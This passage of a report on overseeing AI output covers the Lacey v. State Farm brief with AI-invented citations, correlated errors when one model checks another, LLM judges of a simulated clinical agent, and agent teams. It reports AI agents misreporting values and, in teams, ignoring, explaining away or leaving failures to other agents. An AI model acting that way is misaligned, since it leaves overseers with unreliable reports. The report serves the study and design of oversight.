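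The ticks next to the requirements may be to blame. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand from the agent's own record, so the ticks were not an independent check on its work. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. Each study had only 12 people, so none of these results is precise. Participants could also search the web and redo the task, which may have narrowed the difference between the displays.

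The list of assumptions is still worth copying. In the letters office, a draft could include a line such as "This assumes that the decision reached the citizen on 4 April," next to the scanned envelope. The clerk could then check the assumption against the postmark, which the model did not write, whereas a tick next to "Deadline verified" would only make her feel safer.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

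In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages within a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Fortune that it has no such requirement, and its own statement calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools false. The rule may have been a proposal that Amazon dropped, or a misunderstanding, so it is not a safe example of what large companies do.

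The two sides also disagree about the cause. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), again citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted this before the meeting. Amazon says none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

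If Amazon's account is right, a second engineer who only read the resulting change might have missed the problem. A senior colleague who knew that the wiki was out of date could have caught it, because she had information that the tool lacked. But a senior engineer who has to sign off on every AI-assisted change would soon be in the same position as a user with hundreds of approval prompts. According to Roytburg, an Amazon executive wrote that the company would also add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. This more selective measure would concentrate reviewers' time on the changes that could do the most damage, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

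Amazon also said that its systems let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have. An extra approval might have prevented the mistake, but tighter limits on what one change can affect would have reduced the damage from any mistake, with or without AI.

### Limits and undo buttons

An approval prompt is a safeguard only if somebody recognises the dangerous action in the few seconds before it happens. A company can also limit what the agent is able to do, or make sure that it can undo the damage. The difference is easier to see in a formula:

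expected loss = dangerous actions attempted × chance that the check misses one × average loss from each

Approval lowers the second factor. Limiting access lowers the number of dangerous actions that can take effect. For example, an agent without the password for the customer database can't delete it. Being able to restore things as they were lowers the average loss.

Take the company whose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a year at €1,000 each. Suppose it could undo nine in ten of them for €50 each. The average loss would fall to €145, and the yearly losses would be roughly:

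| Safeguard | Nothing can be undone | Nine in ten can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | €1,000,000 | €145,000 |
| A person approves every action | €864,000 | €125,000 |
| Automated check | €110,000 | €16,000 |
| Both | €104,000 | €15,000 |

The costs are invented, but the rates come from the experiment. Being able to undo mistakes, with nobody checking anything, saves far more than having a person approve every action. It also makes every other safeguard less critical.

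Auto mode lets agents edit a project's files freely because version control stores every earlier version. But version control doesn't cover databases, emails or payments, and backups help only if the agent can't damage them too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and its recovery data. Jarmak notes that a warning in an agent's instructions doesn't reduce the harm the agent is able to do.

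Someone also has to notice the damage in time. A company that finds out after six months that an agent has been rounding invoices wrongly can't simply restore the old files. Some damage is permanent however quickly someone notices it, such as the publication of a customer's medical records.

Limits have to cover those cases, but people can set them badly. Amazon blames a December outage of one of its cloud services on a wrongly configured access role, which gave a user broader permissions than intended, and has since required peer review for access to production systems. Limits that users write for themselves may be particularly weak. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules the participants wrote in advance blocked fewer unwanted actions than either approval of each action or an automated check. An organisation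 has an advantage over those participants because a specialist can write and test one set of limits for everyone.

Developers seem to want both reliability and control. Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more freedom, and 66% of the answers mentioned reliability, while 59% mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo what it has done. Only 19% mentioned undoing, perhaps because programmers take version control for granted.

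The letters office can't use version control to undo a letter it has sent. If its model were also to send replies and handle refunds, the office could let it read case files and write drafts freely, but give it no access to the payment system. Replies could wait in a queue until four o'clock. Until then, a program would check their deadlines against the calendar, and clerks could withdraw any reply. A person would need to approve only refunds and letters that disclose personal information, because nobody can take these back. If there are 20 of these a day, a clerk with two hours to review them has six minutes for each.

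## Court filings: invented citations that passed several lawyers

In a California lawsuit in 2025, lawyers at two firms filed a brief (a written legal argument) that cited two cases that don't exist. They wrote it from an outline that one of them had researched with AI. He didn't tell the others, so unlike someone who approves a coding agent's commands, they didn't know they were working from a machine's output. Each lawyer assumed that somebody else had checked the citations or would do so.

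### How the outline reached the court

Jackie Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm over its handling of a claim. She wanted internal documents that the company was withholding as privileged (legally confidential). The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle the dispute over the documents. On 7 April 2025, he asked both sides for a short brief, due a week later. His sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025) includes sworn statements by three of Lacey's lawyers, which show how the draft of her brief passed between them.

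Trent Copeland, a partner at the firm Ellis George, was preparing for a trial and had little time. He researched with Google's Gemini and two AI tools for lawyers, CoCounsel and one from Westlaw, and turned his notes into an outline. An associate at a second firm, K&L Gates, used the outline to write the brief.

| Hand-off | What the receivers knew about AI | What people assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April: Copeland emails the outline to the associate and a partner at K&L Gates | Nothing | The associate thought the citations had already passed a check. Copeland thought the people writing the brief would check them. |
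| 11–13 April: the associate sends drafts to Copeland and the K&L Gates partner | Copeland knew, the partner did not | The partner thought Copeland's firm would check the citations before filing. |
| 14 April: Copeland's firm files the brief | Wilner knew nothing | Copeland thought somebody had done the check. |

The associate did check the cases he had found himself. He trusted the others because he used to work at Ellis George and knew its standards. That trust might have been reasonable if Copeland had done all the research, but Copeland's reputation was not evidence that Gemini was accurate.

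K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they had completed training on them. The block made no difference here because the AI's research arrived in an email from a trusted colleague. Nuclear analysts would treat these successive reviewers as highly dependent, but the more basic problem was that none of the lawyers checked the outline's citations. Teams of AI agents can also leave a job undone because each agent leaves it to another.

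### Two corrections and ten errors

Wilner found the brief persuasive and looked up several of the cases it cited. One didn't seem to exist, and a long quotation from another was not in the court's opinion. About four hours after receiving the brief, he asked the lawyers to check those two citations.

They sent a new version two hours later. It fixed the two problems Wilner had found but still contained about half a dozen others. The associate's covering email described the two references as "inadvertently included" and didn't mention AI, which he didn't know had been used. The K&L Gates partner thought that trouble uploading the brief had probably caused the errors and that there were no more.

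The lawyers should have suspected the other citations too, because whatever produced one invented case may well have produced others. A law firm could require a check of every citation in a document once one is found to be invented. Here, Wilner had to order that check. The lawyers then listed ten faulty citations: two invented cases, six real cases with wrong or invented quotations, and two with only a wrong page number. Wilner himself counted about nine faulty citations out of 27.

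Wilner refused to consider the brief and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He did not penalise individual lawyers, because they had admitted their mistakes and apologised. Lacey was not at fault and did not have to pay, but he denied her the documents she wanted. He wrote that he had come close to putting the invented material in a judicial order.

### How common such cases are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of similar cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported on 23 November that it contained 2,334. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) explains that he includes a case only if a court has found or implied that somebody relied on material an AI invented. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes some exceptions. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports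 that most cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

The database can't show how often filings contain such errors, because it doesn't count the filings without them. It also omits errors that nobody noticed or that a judge didn't mention. Charlotin thinks the total is small, all things considered.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Some of this decline may disappear as he adds more cases. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 cases on 4 June and had grown by 789 less than six months later. Only 493 of those are from the third and fourth quarters, and June alone is unlikely to account for the other 296, so he has probably been adding many older cases.

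Large firms with rules on AI make these errors too. On 9 April 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing lawyers found that it misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed several authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek. The firm already required training and told its lawyers to verify anything an AI produced. In a letter to the judge, quoted in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, a senior partner wrote that staff had not followed these policies. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm's ordinary review also missed the errors. Review matters most when lawyers have not verified the AI's output, so a firm should test whether its review catches errors in that situation.

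### Three checks on a citation

A citation can go wrong in several ways, and the cheapest check finds only the crudest errors:

| Check | How to do it | Typical effort | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A program looks it up | Seconds | Invented cases |
| Is the quotation accurate? | A program or an assistant compares it with the opinion | A minute or two | Invented or altered quotations, wrong page numbers |
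| Does the case support the claim? | A lawyer reads the case | Minutes to hours | Real cases that decide something else |

The effort estimates are rough. The first check is easy to automate. Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers software that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million known ones. It would probably have found both invented cases in the Lacey brief before filing. The second check is almost as mechanical, though someone may have to decide whether an omission changes the meaning. This check would have found the other eight faulty citations on the lawyers' list.

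The third check requires legal judgement, and the corrections in the Lacey brief show why the first two can't replace it. The original brief quoted a real case, *National Steel*, as holding that an insurer's claims files are not privileged unless a lawyer was involved in writing them, but the court never wrote that. The lawyers replaced the quotation with a real sentence from the opinion, which gives only the general principle that courts should interpret privilege narrowly. The new quotation was accurate but gave Lacey's argument much weaker support.

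They also replaced one of the invented cases with a real one from the Arizona Supreme Court. The sentence it was meant to support claimed that California courts are especially sceptical of broad privilege claims in disputes like Lacey's. Wilner noted that the Arizona case may have relied partly on California law. A program that looks up cases would have accepted the citation either way, because the case exists.

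Passing the first check is therefore weak evidence that a citation will pass the other two. Ten of the 27 citations in the Lacey brief (37%) were faulty. Two of those ten cited invented cases, but even among the other 25 citations, eight (32%) were faulty. A reader who saw green ticks beside those 25 might easily have concluded that the research was sound. The ticks in the Magentic-UI study may have given false confidence in the same way.

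False assurance may become a bigger problem as the tools improve. An assistant connected to a database of real cases is less likely to invent one, but it can still misdescribe what it finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools with such connections still produced false information 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

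*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer in a Delaware dispute whose opponents had found invented quotations in his brief. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The new brief would have passed the first check, and the second would have had no quotations to compare.

Hicks points out two more problems that these checks can miss. A later court may have overturned the case, which lawyers usually find out from a paid database. The assistant may also have conceded a point or dropped a strong argument, and only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice.

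The letters office could use the same three checks when a model drafts a letter refusing a refund under a particular rule. A program can confirm that the rule exists and that the letter quotes it correctly, but a clerk still has to decide whether the rule applies to this citizen.

### When checking costs as much as the work

Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the effort of such checks the verification burden. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), which the Kansas Press Association republished, she argues that writers usually know when their text is good enough, but checkers can't tell when to stop because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

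Checking also takes time, because she has to correct each error she finds and then check the correction. It is discouraging too, since an hour of careful work may turn up no errors. Feigh cites a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial is weak evidence about current coding tools. Feigh also cites research showing gains in office work, and does not claim that checking always cancels out the benefit.

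A lawyer can estimate the balance for her own work:

time saved = w − (g + n × v + x × r)

Here w is the time the job takes without the assistant, g is the time to get a draft from it, n is the number of items to check, v is the time to check each item, x is the number of errors found, and r is the time to correct and recheck each error.

Suppose a brief with 27 cases normally takes a lawyer 20 hours: six to find the cases, nine to read them at 20 minutes each, and five to write. With the assistant, she has a draft in one hour. She still spends nine hours reading the cases, and correcting ten errors at 18 minutes each takes three more. The total is 13 hours, so she saves seven. If she also repeats the six-hour search to make sure that the assistant hasn't missed an important case, she saves only one hour. Four more errors would then make using the assistant slower than doing the work herself.

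If she skips all the checks, she finishes in one hour. People notice this saving first, and it explains much of the temptation to skip checks. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it.

Using an assistant to write the draft is pointless when errors do serious harm and the only adequate check is to do the work again. It makes more sense when the answer is hard to produce but easy to check, or when errors do so little harm that checking a sample is enough. A lawyer could also give the assistant a smaller part of the job. If it only suggests cases, and she reads them and writes the argument herself, checking its suggestions is work she would have done anyway.

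### Labelling a draft at hand-off

Copeland wrote in his statement that he should have told his colleagues he had used AI. They might then have checked his citations as carefully as their own. Not knowing that AI was used appears to be common, or at least a common defence. In Ars Technica's *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, the most popular excuse is that the lawyer didn't know AI had helped to draft the filing.

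A label that only mentions AI may have little effect, however, since it did not lead the Greek teachers to correct wrong marks more often. The label will also become less informative as AI use spreads. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work. If nearly every draft has the same label, readers will have as little reason to notice it as the operators at Milford Haven had to notice a high-priority alarm.

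Recording which checks someone has done would be more useful. Copeland's outline could have had three columns beside each citation, one per check, where whoever did the check would put their initials. The columns would have been empty for the AI's cases, so the associate could not have assumed that Ellis George had checked them. An empty box should always mean that nobody has done the check. A firm could also refuse to file a brief until one named person has done any missing checks, so that nobody can leave the job to the next reader.

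### Whether the courts' responses work

Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, lawyers who present a document to the court already certify that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as they can tell after a reasonable inquiry. Some judges now ask for more, including a Pennsylvania judge described in Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*, who requires people to identify the AI-generated parts of a document, name the tools they used and certify that they have checked every citation.

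Such a certificate would help if it made the signer ask who had done the check. It would help less with a signer like Copeland, who already believed that somebody had. In the Delaware case, the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The wording matters too. UNC Law Library quotes a new court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist and are "accurately cited", which a lawyer could read as covering only the first two checks.

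When lawyers disclose that they used AI, the judge and the other side know where to look for errors, but part of the checking shifts to them. Disclosure also depends on everyone passing the information along. The K&L Gates lawyers didn't know AI had been used, so they could not have disclosed it.

Sanctions vary widely. The Lacey firms paid $31,100. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for invented citations and evasive answers about them. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only told a lawyer to be more careful, though one judge wanted sanctions.

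There is little sign that sanctions have reduced errors. A New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first case of this kind to become famous. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland bar, gives these American figures from Charlotin's data:

| Year | Cases | Fines and other payments ordered | Referrals for discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | – | – |
| 2024 | 37 | – | – |
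| 2025 | 524 | 97 (19%) | 59 (11%) |
| 2026, to late July | 668 | 58 (9%) | 21 (3%) |

Many more people were using AI by 2025, and without sanctions there might have been even more cases. But fines became less common just before the number of recorded cases began to fall, which makes it harder to credit fines with the decline. Some of the 2026 cases may still end in a fine.

Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. That is plausible, especially for invented cases, which are the easiest errors for software to prevent. But he has an interest in that explanation because he offers an automatic citation checker. A fall in invented cases also wouldn't show that lawyers are misdescribing real cases less often, since those errors are harder to notice and less likely to reach his database.

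Nobody seems to have compared error rates in similar courts with and without one of these measures. A court could start by using a citation lookup on a year's filings, including some from before it introduced a certificate, to see whether invented cases had become rarer. For the third check, it would have to pay lawyers to read the cited cases in a random sample of briefs. Reading 27 cases for each of 100 briefs, at 20 minutes per case, would take about 900 hours.

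## Using one model to check another

Organisations that are short of reviewers often have a second model check the first one's work. Lawyers, for example, would need about 900 hours to read the cases behind 100 briefs, and a language model could do it much faster and more cheaply. The second model can catch many errors, but language models tend to make the same mistakes, so two can agree and both be wrong.

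### How common the practice is

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study led from UC Berkeley, surveyed 306 people who build AI agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. Among these systems, 52% used a language model to judge the agent's work, 74% relied on people, and 39% did both, so about one in eight used a model as judge without people. These figures are rough, because every question was optional and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events. Evaluating an agent can also mean testing it during development, whereas the automated check on coding agents' commands reviews each piece of finished work.

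The practice has spread beyond software teams. In a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, some used one AI to fact-check another, and 56% had based a major decision on AI output that proved wrong or misleading (Woollacott, 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*).

### Models often make the same mistakes

Two models have correlated errors if one is more likely to be wrong on questions the other gets wrong. Nuclear analysts would call this dependence. Errors can be correlated because the models learned from much of the same text, or because some questions are harder than others.

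Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured it with multiple-choice questions. They took pairs of models, looked only at the questions that both got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Collection of test results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
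| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but on Helm the difference was only about two percentage points, and accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Buying the two best models from different companies may therefore add less variety than a manager expects. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

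Some of the agreement between accurate models may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two good models can both give the right answer and be marked wrong. These wrongly marked answers make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors because it makes fewer real ones.

In the letters office, a second model could work out each appeal deadline from the case file, and a program could flag any draft with a different date. An error would get through only if both models arrived at the same wrong date. Suppose the first model gets 30 deadlines wrong and the second gets ten of those wrong too. If they choose the same wrong date in 60% of those ten cases, six bad letters pass the check. At 33%, about three would. Dates allow many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice question, so the models should agree by chance less often, but two models that misread a postmark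 the same way will still produce the same date.

Kim and colleagues also had some models judge others by comparing the others' answers with their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models by marking right answers wrong. An office that uses an old, cheap model to check a new one should therefore expect it to mark some of the new model's best answers wrong.

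### How much two checkers can miss together

Knowing how often each checker misses an error is not enough to work out how often both will. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the limits for two models that judge the same claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each one wrongly accepts, the share that both accept lies in this range:

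max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ both accept ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The share of errors that two checkers both miss can't exceed the better checker's miss rate, since any error that checker catches isn't missed by both. If the two fail independently, the share is the product of their miss rates, p₁ × p₂. It falls below the product only if their failures are negatively related, meaning that each tends to catch what the other misses.

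If one checker misses 10% of errors and another misses 5%, together they miss 0.5% when their failures are independent, and at worst 5%, when the first checker misses every error the second one misses. The letters office's model writes about 7,500 bad drafts in a year of 250 working days. About 38 of these would get past both checkers in the first case and 375 in the second, even though each checker's own miss rate is the same in both.

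An exact formula uses the correlation ρ between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues tested the common advice to pair models from different families, such as one from Meta and one from Google. They ran 15 models from five families on five sets of claims, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing across families cut the correlation between paired models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

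This follows from the formula. In the example with 10% and 5%, the same cut in correlation reduces the shared misses from 2.9% to 2.2%. But if the checker from the other family misses 10% of errors instead of 5%, the shared misses rise to 3.3%. An office that picks a less accurate checker for variety can therefore miss more errors.

Adding more models has the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information.

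They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. In the tests on text answers, this revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The method can't detect an error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so finding no contradictions doesn't show that two models are reliable.

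### A hundred planted errors

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of combining models. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, by altering some passages and deleting others, and had AI systems review them. The best of the 11 systems in the results, a version of GPT-5.5, found 71 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the 11 systems found 93.

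Running the same model again did not turn up more errors, but using a different system did. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, found only 57 errors, but it added more to the best model's results than any other system. It cost about $50 a paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5.

Even so, the systems' misses overlapped. If the misses had been independent, all 11 systems would have missed only about one error in 6,500. Instead, they all missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A missing statement leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. The letters office has the same problem with a refusal that doesn't mention the right to appeal, but a program can check each refusal for a list of required statements.

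Reaching the total of 93 also takes extra work for the reader, which the study did not measure. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and all 11 systems together made 3,641. Someone who read them all instead of only the best system's would find 22 more planted errors, or one for every 142 extra comments. Many of those comments presumably repeat each other or point out real faults in the original papers, but nobody counted how many were false alarms. A language model decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

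### Judging a clinical agent's actions

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) counted false alarms. The study used AI agents that look up laboratory results and order medicines in a simulated patient record system. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped blood test. Six language models then judged each run.

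The judges saw different amounts of information. The last two columns give how much more often they flagged a faulty run than the correct run it came from, in percentage points:

| What the judges saw | Correct runs flagged | Final answer unchanged by the error | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −1 | 0 |
| The agent's actions as well | 39% | 46 | 16 |
| The record system's responses as well | 7% | 81 | 68 |
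| The agent's reasoning as well | 6% | 81 | 59 |

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct runs and still couldn't tell them from the faulty ones. In many cases this was impossible, because an agent that skips a blood test may give the same final answer as one that does it. False alarms fell most when the judges could compare the agent's actions with the patient's record. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't improve the results overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing that the agent had misreported a value. For an office, this means the case file is more useful to the checking model than the first model's explanation.

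The judges also differed in how many errors they caught and how many correct runs they flagged. Given the full run, gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of the errors but flagged 14% of the correct runs, while Gemma 3 27B caught 85% and flagged 3%. At these rates, gpt-oss would miss one of the office's 30 bad drafts a day and flag about 136 good ones, while Gemma would miss four or five and flag about 29. MedGemma, a version of Gemma trained for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any. As with hospital alarms, a smaller share of warnings is right when errors are rare. If 5% of runs were faulty, 63% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right, but if 1% were faulty, only 25% would be.

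In Ghafouri's study, combining all six judges barely helped. The strongest single judge flagged faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than correct ones, and the combination reached about 85. The apparent conflict with Litvak's result comes from how the two studies count. Litvak's total can only grow as systems are added because false alarms aren't subtracted, while Ghafouri's measure falls when judges flag correct runs.

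A different kind of checker added much more. Ghafouri wrote a program that applied fixed rules to each run, using the full patient record, and compared it with the verdict of most of the judges:

| Planted error | Caught by the program | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped blood test | 100% | 95% |
| Agent misreported a value | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong medical code | 0% | 100% |
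| All eight types | 71% | 87% |

Together, the two checkers caught 97% of the errors. One missed 29% and the other missed 13%, so if their misses had been independent, both would have missed 3.8% of the errors (0.29 × 0.13) and together they would have caught about 96%. The actual overlap in their misses was slightly smaller, which is rare and happens when each checker tends to catch what the other misses.

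The result makes the program look somewhat better than it is. Ghafouri kept only correct runs that had passed the program's check, so it could not raise a false alarm on them. Real errors may also fit its rules less neatly than planted ones. But the table shows a sensible way to divide the work, since a program can reliably confirm that a blood test came before an order, while a language model is better at detecting an order for the wrong test.

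### People who see the model's answer

A model's errors overlap less with people's errors than with another model's. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a model is lying. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

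Groups of three people, deciding by the most common answer, got 62.5% of the questions right without help, and Sonnet got 65.3%. Always picking the right answer when either source had it would have scored 78.0%, the highest score possible from choosing between the two. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human answer and the model's, mostly based on confidence, but even the best rule for each combination scored 0.3 points below the better single source on average.

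The study also tested giving people AI help before they answered. In one version, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

| Questions answered correctly by people | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's suggestions: all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet's suggestions: questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
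| Gemini's smaller questions: all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's smaller questions: questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, people did better overall but corrected far fewer of its errors. Out of 1,000 questions, Gemini got about 366 wrong. People working alone answered 132 of those correctly, while people with its help answered only about 80 correctly. The people with help made up for this with about 73 more right answers on questions that Gemini got right. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would see a gain of two percentage points, although the people had become a weaker check on the model.

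Help from a model also made people worse at recognising dangerous plans. They identified 89.7% of them without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions.

Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions does not establish that the help caused the differences. They also sorted the questions by what each model answered on its own, which was not always the advice people saw. Still, the pattern matches the experiments with physicians. In the letters office, the clerk should therefore finish her own check before she sees the second model's verdict.

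### When every agent leaves safety to another

Some organisations go further and have a team of agents divide up the tasks and review each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis. They were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. None of the agents could do both, so the results show which goal they favoured.

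One test compared a single agent with a team of agents on writing a program to detect sepsis. The team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with the team's program than with the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A test of one agent, or of a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

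Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, so they noticed fewer of its failures. When they did notice one, they often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

More review did not reliably help. The researchers gave each coder a reviewer, had coders review each other, and had the manager review everyone. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped with some models. The more successful remedies were a safety lead, a coder with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, and a safety specification, which the manager wrote and shared before dividing up the work. These are the average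 effects on the sepsis task:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Lead and specification | 32 points | 62% |

The last column suggests that the lead helped mostly by getting someone to test the finished program and fix its faults. The specification seems to have made the agents more cautious within their own parts, but it did not make testing more common. By itself, the specification helped only modestly, and only with some models. Only the lead and the specification together worked reliably across all of them.

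All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model labelled their behaviour. The explanation also fits the news task less well. In that task, testing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. Catching more sepsis cases meant treating more patients at $4,000 each, so a hospital that cared more about cost might have preferred the basic team's program.

The finding is still a warning for an office that keeps adding checking models. If one model checks a letter's tone, another its quotations and a third its layout, all three could approve a letter with the wrong deadline. A clerk or an agent needs to compare the finished reply with the citizen's letter and have the power to hold the reply back.

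### Measuring what a second model adds

A second model is most likely to add protection if it has information that the first lacked or misread, such as the scanned letter instead of the first model's summary. Combining the second model with a different method, such as a program that checks dates and required statements, also helps. But the office can't tell from the design alone how often the checkers will miss the same errors.

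It can find out with a collection of letters that contain known errors, some planted and some from audits. Suppose the clerks and the second model separately check 100 such letters. The clerks miss 20 errors, the model misses 30, and both miss 15. Gorbett and colleagues suggest measuring what share of the better checker's misses the other one catches:

coverage = 1 − (missed by both / missed by the better checker) = 1 − 15/20 = 25%

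In the earlier example, the clerks let six bad replies through each day. With a coverage of 25%, the second model would reduce this to 4.5. A manager who knew only that the model catches 70% of errors and assumed independence would have expected 1.8.

With only 20 misses, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, so the office should keep adding letters to the collection. It should also run the second model on correct letters to count false alarms, and repeat both tests when either model changes. The collection will underrepresent errors that the auditors also overlook. Complaints from citizens and successful appeals are one way to find these.

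## Utah prescriptions: reducing review in stages

An office that has measured how often its model and its checkers fail may want to check less. Utah is testing how to do this with AI systems that prescribe medicines. At first, physicians approve every prescription before it goes out. If that goes well, they review prescriptions afterwards, and finally only a sample. Whether this is safe depends on how much the state can infer from a clean record at one stage.

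### Two pilots

In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI prescriptions for mild to moderate acne to adults in Utah. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer health questions and upload photos of their face. The system then picks from a short list of skin treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists "hard stops", including pregnancy, severe acne and an age under 18, for which the system must refuse patients or pass them to a clinician.

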